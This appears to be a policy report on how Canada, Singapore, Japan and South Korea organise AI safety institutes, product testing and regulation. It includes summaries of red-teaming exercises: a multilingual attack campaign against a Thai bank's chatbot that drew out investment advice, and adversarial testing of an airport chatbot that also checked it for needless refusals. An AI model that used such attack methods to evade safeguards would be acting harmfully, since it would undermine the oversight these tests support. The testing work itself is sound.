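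Papernot suggested getting around this by using cryptographic methods that would shift more of the cost of testing and monitoring a system for a particular property from the regulator or the public to the developer. Developing such methods is a good use of academic research, since no government could solve the problem just by hiring more testers. But someone would still have to persuade or oblige companies to use them.

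Access to models is a bigger problem than money. Academics can study open-weight models without permission, and these suit some of the funded work, such as Gauthier Gidel's project at Mila to develop automatic ways of finding weaknesses in language models. For deeper work on closed models, academics need the companies' consent, as Britain's testers do. Régis said the programme would keep in touch with industry through the three national institutes, which have teams for working with companies. The Canadian institute also signed an agreement with Cohere in 2025, but Cohere does not train frontier models.

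The programme can also be slow to respond to what ministers need to know. A researcher who wins a one-year grant in June will still be working on the same question in the spring, whatever happens in the meantime. The government-directed projects are meant to fill this gap, and a separate advisory group helps set the institute's research priorities. After a mass shooting in 2026, the institute faced an urgent question that neither CIFAR's researchers nor the National Research Council was well placed to answer.

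### After the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier but had not told the police. *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI staff had considered telling them.

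In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), described what happened. An automated system detected the shooter's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They banned the user but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before it would contact the police. The shooter had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public.

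Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) quotes him as disappointed that the company had brought "no substantial new safety measures". In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and further work on the rules for reporting threats. She wrote that OpenAI had already loosened those rules and would now report the account it had banned in June. Her letter did not mention the Canadian institute.

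The institute became involved in March, after Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI agreed to send the government a report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users, and that Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the report and advise his office.

Solomon's account of what the institute could see changed within three weeks. On 10 April, he said that it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report. "We will get accountability," he promised (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). By 30 April, he was saying that this process had not finished. He told reporters that the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", in talks that covered sensitive information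 about the company's algorithms (Lethbridge News Now, 2026, *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*).

The institute served as the minister's technical adviser but had no authority to investigate, so it had to negotiate with OpenAI over which evidence it could use to assess the company. The minister's backing and strong public anger probably helped, since they gave OpenAI good reason to look cooperative. Even so, almost three months after the shooting, the two sides had not agreed on what the institute would receive. Meanwhile, Solomon was holding back on new rules because, he said, the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate". The negotiations were therefore also delaying the government's decision on whether to regulate.

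The institute's design only partly explains this weakness. Solomon pointed out that the software had flagged the shooter and that people had decided not to call the police. To judge that decision, the government needed OpenAI's internal rules and records, which testing the model would not have supplied. Even access like the British institute's would not have been enough, because a company's agreement to let outsiders test its models for hacking skills does not cover its files on individual users. Canada might have been in a stronger position if Parliament had passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022. The bill died in January 2025, two months after the institute's launch, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament.

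On 6 May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and colleagues from three provinces published the results of a joint investigation, which found that OpenAI had broken Canadian privacy law when it trained ChatGPT, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). The commissioners could assess the company against a law, whereas the institute could only offer the minister its opinion.

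### More money for the institute, new powers for a regulator

On 4 June 2026 the government published a new national strategy, *AI for All*, with another C$50 million for the institute, equal to its original budget. The money is for technical research, evaluations and tracking new risks, which would move the institute closer to the British model. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) promised "transparent evaluations of AI models", while the ministry's briefing four days later called them "transparency evaluations". The first phrase suggests tests with published results, and the second suggests tests of how open a company is, so the institute's new job is not entirely clear.

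On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and AI chatbots. Two weeks after the shooting, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of McGill University, had called for online harms law to cover chatbots. As late as 30 April, ministers had not decided whether to do this.

JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls one part of the bill a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. That part would require companies to report how they decide when to tell the police that a user may harm others. The institute had spent the spring trying to get something close to this by agreement. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, according to the law firm Osler's summary, *Bill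 C-34 at a glance*.

Canada chose to put the legal powers in a new regulator and keep the institute as a research and advisory body. This protects the institute's relationship with companies and researchers, but the regulator will need technical advice, and the institute is the obvious source. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, called the bill a good first step but said that much would depend on the details (rdnewsnow, *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation*, 2026).

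The government is also backing research outside the institute. In September 2026 Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million, as much as six times the institute's new funding, in LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also holds one of the Catalyst Grants. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) describes LawZero's aim as a new form of AI that is trustworthy by design. The investment could give Canadian researchers an advanced system of their own to study, but it would not give them greater access to the foreign models that Canadians already use.

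The new regulator would take time to set up. Torys (2026), another law firm, noted that the cabinet would first have to choose a responsible minister, appoint the commission's members and chair, and find it a head office. The commission would then have to publish each regulation in draft for public comment.

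## How does Singapore bring companies into testing AI products?

Singapore puts much of its effort into testing finished products that use AI, such as a hospital's tool for reading medical reports or an airport's chatbot. A hospital may depend on an American model, but it controls its own software and can let a tester examine it. This testing therefore needs cooperation from the organisations that use AI, not from frontier developers.

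### Who does what

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry, leads this work. In May 2022 it released AI Verify, a framework that companies can use to check their own AI products. It is mostly a checklist about process, with items such as whether an organisation regularly tests its AI for possible harms. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* lists Google, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS among the companies the agency consulted.

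IMDA then set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to bring in companies and programmers from around the world. The Foundation had about 200 member organisations by mid-2025. Its free tools include Project Moonshot, released in May 2024. *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes it as one of the first open-source tools to combine benchmarks with red-teaming. A benchmark is a standard set of questions with a marking scheme, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

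The Singapore AI Safety Institute is part of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). In June 2022, IMDA and the National Research Foundation promised the centre S$50 million for work on subjects such as privacy, data sharing and digital identity, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. Two years later, the government made the centre the country's AI safety institute. According to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page, the centre still houses the institute, and the grant, which began in October 2022, funds the centre's work as a whole. The S$50 million therefore doesn't show how much Singapore spends on AI safety.

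Broadly, the institute does research and joins tests with other countries, IMDA writes guidance, and the Foundation deals with companies. The Foundation is less independent than Canada's CIFAR because it belongs to a regulator.

### What a test of the model alone misses

An application is a product built around a model. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons for testing applications separately from the models they use. First, the harm a mistake causes depends on context, so one that hardly matters on a staff helpdesk could injure a patient in a hospital. Second, an application has many more parts that can fail than a model does.

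Singapore's public health chatbot has a long chain of such parts. When someone asks it a question aloud, one program turns the speech into text and another masks personal details. Filters then check for harmful content and relevance, and a search finds suitable passages on the government's HealthHub website. The model then writes an answer, which another program reads out. If the search found the wrong page, even a good model would give a bad answer.

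For example, Changi General Hospital, a public hospital, built a tool that reads the reports from a patient's colonoscopy and tissue samples and recommends when the patient should have the next examination. The tool uses a version of Anthropic's Claude with extra training. It has to extract eight facts, such as the number and size of any polyps, and then apply American medical guidelines to them. Testing Claude alone could show that it understands medical English, but not whether it miscounts polyps when given the hospital's own instructions and reports.

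SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the whole tool in several steps, which AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes:

1. Hospital staff and medical experts wrote down the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised cases.
2. SoftServe compared the tool's facts with the correct ones.
3. It compared the tool's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
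4. It put the tool's facts through a simple program containing the guideline's rules, to see whether the recommendation followed from them.

The tool sometimes made the right recommendation from wrong facts. For example, a guideline might call for an early return visit if a patient has either many polyps or one large one. If a patient has both and the tool gets the size wrong, it still makes the correct recommendation because the number of polyps is enough to require an early visit. A tester who checked only recommendations would miss the error, which could delay the return visit of another patient who has only one large polyp.

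The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential. Even with a perfect score on 100 cases, the true error rate could still have been almost 3%.

In banking, whether a chatbot's answer counts as a failure can depend on who runs the chatbot. The technology arm of KASIKORNBANK, a large Thai bank, built a chatbot called Jingjai to answer its employees' questions about insurance and benefits. It is supposed to provide facts, not advice. Vulcan, a security company, created 1,276 test cases by combining 11 kinds of threat with 29 attack techniques and four ways of writing (Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters). According to AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, the chatbot answered one request in Thai by naming shares to buy. A general-purpose chatbot might do that without breaking its developer's rules, but a bank has to worry about the law on investment advice.

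Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, although the sample was small. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but Vulcan found that the chatbot had not properly understood them, so the lower rate was not evidence of better safeguards. The chatbot also handled well-known political dangers, such as insults to the Thai monarchy, better than prejudice against people from rural areas, which a developer in California might easily miss.

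These two cases show that products can fail in ways that depend on their setting. Neither case study compares the product with the model on its own, so it is unclear how many of the faults came from the model.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore announced the pilot at the Paris summit in February 2025. The pilot aimed to find good ways to test applications and to build a market for outside testers, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. By May, IMDA and the Foundation had brought together 17 deployers (organisations that had built or used an AI application) and 16 specialist testing firms. Some deployers found their own testers, and the Foundation matched the others with testers. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including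 France, Taiwan and the United States.

Each application had to use at least one large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) and be in use or close to it. The tester could not be the organisation that built or ran the application. IMDA and the Foundation wanted to know how each pair chose which risks to test, designed its tests and dealt with problems, but did not ask for the results. The pilot therefore produced almost no evidence about how safe the 17 products were, though it produced a good deal about testing.

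The deployers included banks, a hospital, an airport and a government science agency. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for the public. Most were fairly modest tools that summarised documents, looked up information or extracted data, and only three used AI agents. Inaccuracy was the most common worry, ahead of breaking industry rules and producing harmful content. Some risks were local. For example, Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies, wanted to know whether the chatbot might offend religious or racial sensitivities there.

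The testers used four main methods, often more than one for the same application:

| Method | What the tester does | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Generates unusual but realistic requests | 10 |
| Product-specific questions | Uses past records, or writes questions from the product's own documents | 9 |
| Red-teaming | Attacks the product, often over several turns of conversation | 7 |
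| Benchmarks | Runs a standard set of questions | 5 |

Benchmarks were useful for general problems such as abusive language or insecure computer code, but they could not show whether a chatbot's answers matched a company's internal documents, because no public benchmark contains those documents. Testers needed their own questions for that, and 13 of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or making suitable ones. Experts had to add new labels to historical records, and privacy rules sometimes prevented testers from seeing the data.

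PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI tested Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval subjected it to thousands of attacks. Guardrails AI invented different types of traveller and used AI to write many questions they might ask. It looked for false or offensive answers, and also checked whether the chatbot refused reasonable questions, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass most safety tests but be useless.

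To mark thousands of answers, testers used a language model as a judge for 13 or 14 of the applications and human reviewers for about as many. An AI judge is fast and can assess qualities such as tone that simple rules cannot. However, it may make errors that are hard to detect, so most testers compared its marks with those of human experts. PwC, which tested tools for two banks, warned that a judge might favour answers from a model of its own family, although it had not seen this happen. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* quotes the Foundation's Shameek Kundu as saying that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust".

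An overall score can be misleading even when the individual answers are marked well. AIDX, a Singaporean start-up, tested the HealthHub chatbot with about 500 benchmark questions and scored the answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) warns that a score of 4.9 could conceal critical risks. For example, if 12 out of 500 answers scored 1 and the rest scored 5, the simple average would still be 4.9.

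The specialists can also get their statistics wrong. In a guest article in the main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that it takes about 10,000 prompts to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. If failures are independent of one another, 10,000 prompts would reveal such a failure only about 63% of the time, and reaching 99.99% would take roughly 92,000. A hospital or an airport that hired a tester would probably not notice the error, which is a good argument for having someone else review testers' work.

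The testing took fairly little time and money. Many pairs needed a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. AIDX's testing of HealthHub took about four weeks, and the computing cost only US$221. The main constraint was experts' time, because doctors and compliance staff had to decide which mistakes mattered, label examples and check the AI judges.

The AI Verify Foundation concluded that companies should choose which risks to test for based on the product, expect to create their own test data, and check intermediate steps as well as final answers. It accepted that using AI judges was often unavoidable, but said human experts should be involved throughout. Participants also wanted official accreditation for testing firms and common standards, so that two testers examining the same product would reach the same result.

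### What followed the pilot

On 7 July 2025, the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It works more like a service that matches companies with testers and offers guidance than a typical regulatory sandbox, where companies usually try out products under supervision or with relaxed rules. Tests can take up to three months and run on either the company's systems or the tester's. Participants publish an account of their methods.

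By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) shows that 17 of these came from the pilot, so the permanent programme had added 13 in about ten months. The new products were more varied and some were riskier. They included AI agents for accounting, a chatbot that gives emotional support to children, and another that answers junior doctors' questions about drug doses. The foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that the tester of a voice program for training students at NTU's medical school found that fixing one fault sometimes caused another. A product may therefore need a full new test after even a small repair.

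IMDA used the pilot's lessons to write a manual, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It published the manual in January, after a public consultation that drew comments from more than 60 companies. An earlier draft covered false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack, and the final version added biased decisions. IMDA tells companies to choose their risks and set a pass mark first, then test the whole product, and then test its parts, particularly if the results are poor. It set no pass mark of its own, because a tool for diagnosing illness needs to be more accurate than one that handles customer enquiries. This is sensible, but it means two companies can both follow the manual and disagree about what is safe enough.

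The manual is voluntary. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI, to spread its testing methods more widely. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. If other countries adopt it, companies that have never dealt with Singapore could use methods its regulator helped develop.

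On 18 May the digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the accreditation scheme that testers had asked for. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes it as reportedly the first in Asia. The Foundation planned to open it in the third quarter. Assessors check a testing firm's technical skill, finances and capacity to do the work, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers the firm, not the products it tests, and the Foundation warns buyers that a test does not cover later changes to a product. This is a serious limit for an application built on a foreign model, because the developer may update the model at any time.

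### Does voluntary testing reach the companies that need it?

Companies that volunteer for testing get some publicity and take little risk. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) offers them an opportunity to "showcase your effort". The results stay with the company and its tester unless one of them asks to share them, and the company can choose not to involve a regulator. The public can therefore learn that a product went through testing without learning whether it passed. A company that expects its product to do badly still has little reason to volunteer.

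The list of participants fits this objection. Many were banks, hospitals or public agencies, which already had regulators or reputations to worry about. Three of the 13 deployers in the 2026 group had also taken part in the pilot. This does not prove that the participants were unusually careful, since nobody has tested a comparable group of companies that stayed away, but it makes the 30 products weak evidence about AI products in general.

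Singapore defends the programme by saying that it was meant to develop methods and a market for testers, and that confidentiality was necessary to get real products to practise on. This defence is convincing on methods. The case studies describe procedures that other testers can copy, and the Thai bank's technology company even allowed the Foundation to publish its chatbot's failures. A government that later wanted to require hospitals to test their AI would first need to know how to test it, what testing costs and who can do it, and Singapore now has some answers.

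There is less evidence of a market. Three testing firms, AIDX, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, handled eight of the 13 applications in the 2026 group, and all three had been in the pilot. Some testers had worked for free, and in 2025 IMDA and the Foundation were working on a plan to pay part of the fees for testing done in Singapore. Demand that depends on official introductions and subsidies may not last without them. The accreditation rules also require a commitment to do business in Singapore, so the scheme is partly industrial policy. This gives the Foundation a reason to present the industry as a success, though it need not make the tests worse.

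The sandbox also excludes tests of the underlying models, so it would not reveal whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. To test for the most extreme risks, like this one, Singapore needs its institute and its agreements with developers.

### An agreement among rival researchers

Singapore has also brought together researchers who work on the models themselves. In April 2025, when many of them were in the city for a large machine-learning conference, it hosted a meeting on AI safety. Researchers came from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities in the United States and China. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the organisers published that May with more than 100 contributors from 11 countries. Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark of MIT, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in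 Beijing and Luke Ong of NTU helped to lead the work.

The document divides safety research into assessing how dangerous a system is, developing systems that reliably do what people intend, and controlling systems once they are in use. The contributors wanted progress in all three areas so that each could make up for failures in the others. For instance, monitoring might catch a dangerous tendency that a test missed.

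Singapore was well placed to host this because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Rival companies can also agree on the need for better ways to measure risk, since none of them loses customers when a competitor gets a better test. Agreeing to delay a product or limit a model's abilities would have been far harder, and the Consensus required neither. It also had no funding of its own, so its influence depends on whether funders and laboratories choose to follow it.

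The meeting has since become a series. Teo announced the accreditation scheme at the 2026 exchange, to an audience that included safety scientists and the firms that test chatbots for banks.

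## How do Japan and South Korea connect their institutes to domestic industry?

Unlike most middle powers, Japan and South Korea have large technology companies of their own, several of which train AI models. None of these companies is a frontier developer, but a government can learn a lot about testing from firms that work in its own language and already deal with its ministries. Both countries set up institutes in 2024 and gave companies a formal role in the work. By mid-2026, the South Korean institute had tested 42 models but published very little about the results. The Japanese institute had published many guides and a free testing tool, but was still planning how to evaluate frontier models itself.

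### Japan's institute and the ministries above it

The Japanese government created its institute in February 2024. The secretariat is part of IPA, a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. (IPA has since changed its English name from Information-technology Promotion Agency to Innovation Platform Agency.) According to an overview from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), two bodies sit above the secretariat. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director assesses projects. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, with responsibilities ranging from defence and policing to health and farming. Five public bodies also take part, including IPA and the research institute RIKEN.

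It makes sense to involve many ministries, because the health ministry knows about hospitals and the economy ministry knows about factories, and neither could easily write safety advice for both. But in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information, and says its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, some of them part-time, while by its own estimate the British institute had about 200. Limits on civil service pay make it harder to hire more.

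Some senior staff at Japan's institute also have jobs elsewhere. The director, Akiko Murakami, worked at IBM Japan before moving to the insurer Sompo, where she is still the group's chief data officer. The institute's technology lead, Nimura, also has a post at IPA (Nimura, 2026). Murakami's job at Sompo shows her how a large company buys and uses AI. It also gives her a stake in an industry that follows the institute's advice, although an insurer has less to gain from a lenient test than a company that builds models.

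### From a guide to a test that companies can run

The institute's best-known products are two guides for companies, one on what to check in an AI system and the other on how to red-team one. In March 2025 the institute extended the first guide to models that handle more than one kind of material, such as text and images, and added detailed procedures to the second after trying the method on a prototype. It defines safety broadly, including fairness, privacy, security and transparency, whereas Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025.

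A company with a guide still has to design and run its own tests. A clinic checking that its chatbot protects privacy, for example, has to write questions that might lead the chatbot to reveal another patient's details, decide which answers count as failures, put the questions to the chatbot and mark the replies. The institute found that the need for specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error was discouraging companies from testing, so in September 2025 it released a free tool with test questions based on the guides. It also published the source code so that companies could adapt the tool or add their own questions.

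A month later it set up a task force of companies to improve the tool. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) names eleven members, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Microsoft, the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks and SB Intuitions, which builds language models for SoftBank. The members described where the tool did and did not match the problems they met in their own businesses, and the institute planned to turn their comments into proposals for new features from April 2026. About 100 people attended a public meeting on the work in February.

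Some of these companies sell the kind of product the tool tests, so they have a reason to prefer easy questions. Outsiders can check for this because the code and questions are public. But developers can also train their models on public questions, as the Canadian institute warned.

NICT, a communications research institute and one of the institute's partner bodies, is working on a system that does not rely on a fixed list. On 14 October 2026 it announced a plan with Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet to put the system into practical use. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤* (2026), the system automatically and repeatedly checks a model with borderline questions that it is hard to tell whether the model should answer. The partners aim to have it running in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027. Industry would be committing more than it does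 through the task force, because the companies would help run a testing service as well as comment on one.

### Working groups for hospitals and robots

The Japan AI Safety Institute's main forum for business is the Business Demonstration Working Group, which it set up in March 2025. More than 30 organisations take part, in four smaller groups. One group covers healthcare, one covers robotics, and the other two cover problems common to every industry, namely data quality and how to check that an AI product meets a standard. Ubie, a health technology company, leads one group, according to the institute's *事業実証WGの成果について* (2026), a presentation of the first year's results. Public bodies lead the other three.

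The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) sets out how an industry-specific group should work. The group's members choose a use of AI, list what could go wrong, write a test scenario and prepare the data for it. They run the test with the institute's tool or in a simulated setting, then improve it. Finally, they publish a guide and data for other companies in the industry.

Singapore's pilot also started from real products, but it paired each company with a specialist tester and let them work out a method. Japan asks a group of organisations to agree on one. A hospital may find it easier to adopt a method that other healthcare organisations helped to write. However, a group that has to agree on a method may leave out a test that a member expects to fail.

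The group also exists to get more companies to use AI. The title of its 2025 vision paper, *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation*, presents testing as a way to spread the technology. This aim probably helps recruitment, since companies have more reason to join a project that may help them sell. It also gives the group a reason to publicise successes more readily than failures.

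Standards could give the voluntary work more force. Members of the institute's staff serve as secretaries on the international committee on AI standards and have chaired the drafting of two Japanese standards. The group on checking products is studying how certification might work for AI. If large buyers began to demand a certificate, suppliers could find it hard to go without one, even if no law required it.

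### A law that relies on cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, promotes the development and use of AI and contains no fines for companies that act unsafely. This fits Japan's earlier approach to governing AI. A timeline from CSIS (2025) lists official principles and guidelines going back to 2019, including guidelines for businesses that the institute now helps to update.

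Article 16 of the Act provides for government investigations into harms such as deepfakes and copyright infringement, and the institute plans to give investigators technical support. A company that depends on its reputation in Japan will probably act on the findings. It is less clear what the government could do about a foreign developer that ignored them.

The Act also led to a national plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025. The plan called for the institute to roughly double its staff immediately and carry out technical evaluations of AI models. Six months later the government was revising it. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft revision promised closer work with foreign governments and AI developers, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos had increased the risk of cyber-attacks. By July the institute had replaced its six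 teams with three, one of which is responsible for evaluation and research.

In its March 2026 report, Japan's institute noted that the British and American institutes were already evaluating models with private companies, and wrote that Japan "needs to explore" such cooperation. It had signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but its plans for third-party evaluation and for testing how people might misuse frontier models were still listed as future work. The report describes no test of a named Japanese company's model. After two years, companies had given the institute their time, their experience and examples of how they use AI, none of which put their reputations at risk.

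### South Korea's institute and its consortium

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory under the science ministry. This placed it among engineers from the start, whereas Japan's institute was set up within an agency that promotes technology.

The institute started a consortium of companies, universities and research bodies the same month. One reason Korean companies might want to join, according to ZUM News, is that safety rules differ from country to country, so companies need to think about foreign regulation and certification while they are still developing a product. The American institute had formed its own consortium earlier that year, with more than 200 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Meta.

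The Korean consortium works through small, detailed projects instead of large meetings. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* proposes that the consortium give the government technical and policy advice, and that the government tell it which policy direction to follow. The consortium would also share its research with the Network, which would send back news of safety work abroad. Because this is a proposal, it is better evidence of the consortium's purpose than of what it has done.

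One fairly modest finished product is the Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a large review of the evidence on AI risks, which the institute published in March 2026. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), the institute's experts translated the report, and members of the consortium supplied examples of Korean law and technology. The edition is useful to Korean readers, but no company had to provide access to a model to produce it.

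### Forty-two models and very few results

The institute's own testing was much more extensive, covering 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, or between two and three a month. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the subjects of the tests, but the list gave almost no results. The main exception was Kanana, a model from Kakao, the company behind South Korea's most popular messaging app. The institute had tested Kanana with the Telecommunications Technology Association, an industry standards body, and the two presented the test as the country's first AI safety evaluation.

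Critics began to ask what the institute was for. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (Lee, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article about the end of "blind" evaluation, links these doubts to the institute's reluctance to publish its results. The article also reports a theory from within the industry about this reluctance. Full results would have compared Korean models, including some from a national project led by the science ministry, with those of the big American companies. The institute belongs to a laboratory under the same ministry, so a poor score could embarrass its superiors. Nobody has shown that this influenced the decision to withhold full results, but the secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dismiss.

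The figure of 42 is also weaker evidence of cooperation than it might seem, because some of the models were open-source and the institute could have tested them without asking anyone. The list does not show how many companies gave the institute special access, or whether any let it test a model before release. It also includes much less than the Canadian institute advises evaluators to report.

The institute changed course in June 2026, when it published a detailed report on a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak private data, although the report identified the models only by letters. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much as possible from future tests unless the company concerned refused, and said some models might remain anonymous at a company's request.

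This is better than a bare list, but the company can still veto publication. Developers have more reason to refuse when their models do badly, so if many refuse, the published scores will make the models look safer as a group than they are. The institute could reduce this problem by reporting how many companies refused, or by publishing combined results that include the models it cannot name.

South Korea's institute has continued to expand its tests. By October 2026 it was examining the latest Korean and foreign models for risks to cybersecurity and national security, and for what AI agents might do on their own, according to *한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (Jung, 2026), a report in the newspaper Electronic Times on a visit to the institute. The reporters also visited Selectstar, a private firm that tests the AI services companies use. South Korea thus has a market for the product testing that Singapore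 promotes, while its institute concentrates on the underlying models.

### A phone company writes the questions

The telecoms company KT, a member of the consortium, has produced two of the more detailed Korean tests. In June 2026 it released XL-SafetyBench, which has 5,500 test items in the languages of ten countries, including South Korea, Japan, the United States, Germany and Turkey. The benchmark measures whether a model is safe and whether it recognises what people in each country find sensitive. Seventeen experts from companies, public bodies and universities worked on it, according to Seo Hyo-bin (2026) in *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*.

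If the items are spread evenly, each country has about 550. If a model fails 10% of them, its true failure rate on similar questions is probably between about 7.5% and 12.5%, allowing for chance in the choice of questions. That is precise enough to detect a model that performs much worse in Korean than in English, but not to rank two models whose failure rates differ by one or two percentage points.

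Twelve days later KT and Korea University released a second benchmark, KSAFE-MM, for models that handle images as well as text. According to Seo Young-uk (2026), in *KT, 한국형 AI 안전성 평가 기준 공개*, the benchmark's Korean subject matter includes fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent. It also includes Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims.

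A Korean expert and a Japanese expert might disagree about whether an answer about Dokdo is acceptable, so a score for cultural sensitivity depends on whose culture the test uses. This limit of national tests does not apply to questions about how to build a weapon.

KT also develops AI models, so it helped write tests that its own products might have to pass. The involvement of the university and outside experts provides some protection against bias, and other researchers can use the published tests to check KT's models themselves. But these are KT's projects with its partners, and they do not show that the institute persuaded companies to reveal anything about their models.

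### A binding law with its fines on hold

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The science ministry, MSIT (2024), presented it as a law to support the industry as well as to build trust. The act provides help with research, training data and data centres, and sets rules for generative AI and for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where a mistake could seriously affect someone's life or rights. It also gives the institute a legal basis, which the British institute lacks.

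The Act took effect in January 2026. The ministry enforces it, and the institute provides technical knowledge. Three of its rules matter most for frontier AI.

The first places extra duties on developers whose models took the most computing power to train. They must assess and reduce the risks of those models and prepare for accidents. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because an efficient model can be highly capable with less of it, but developers can calculate it without an agreed way to measure danger itself. The Korean law seems to let companies decide how they assess risk, since by Schwab and colleagues' count, only the European Union legally required developers to evaluate their models in mid-2026.

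Under the second rule, foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea for officials to deal with. When Canadian ministers wanted answers from OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, they had to rely on meetings and promises. Having a local representative would have made clear who had to reply, though it would not have given ministers the company's records.

The third is a grace period before the government starts imposing fines. It gives companies time to learn the rules and the ministry time to work out what good compliance looks like. While it lasts, the Korean law is closer in practice to the Japanese one than the two texts suggest.

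### Did the law make the difference?

South Korea has a binding law, and its institute has tested 42 models. Japan has a cooperative law, and there are no published tests of its companies' models. South Korea's law was in force for only the last few of the sixteen months of testing, so this difference is not good evidence that the law persuaded companies to cooperate, though they may have cooperated early because they knew it was coming. The simpler explanation is that South Korea set out to test models in a laboratory from the start, and included some that it could test without permission. Japan's working groups also began before its law, and their job was to write methods.

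Public money may give the Korean government more influence over domestic companies than the Act does. The science ministry's national project supports Korean companies trying to build world-class models and assesses their models in stages. *독자 AI 모델 텍스트 평가에 국민도 참여* (Park, 2026) describes the plan for the second stage, in August 2026, which added 200 members of the public to the usual benchmarks and expert reviewers. A company that wants to stay in the project has to let outsiders examine its model. This would not work on OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not need the support. South Korea signed agreements with them and with Google DeepMind between April and June 2026 to get access to their models.

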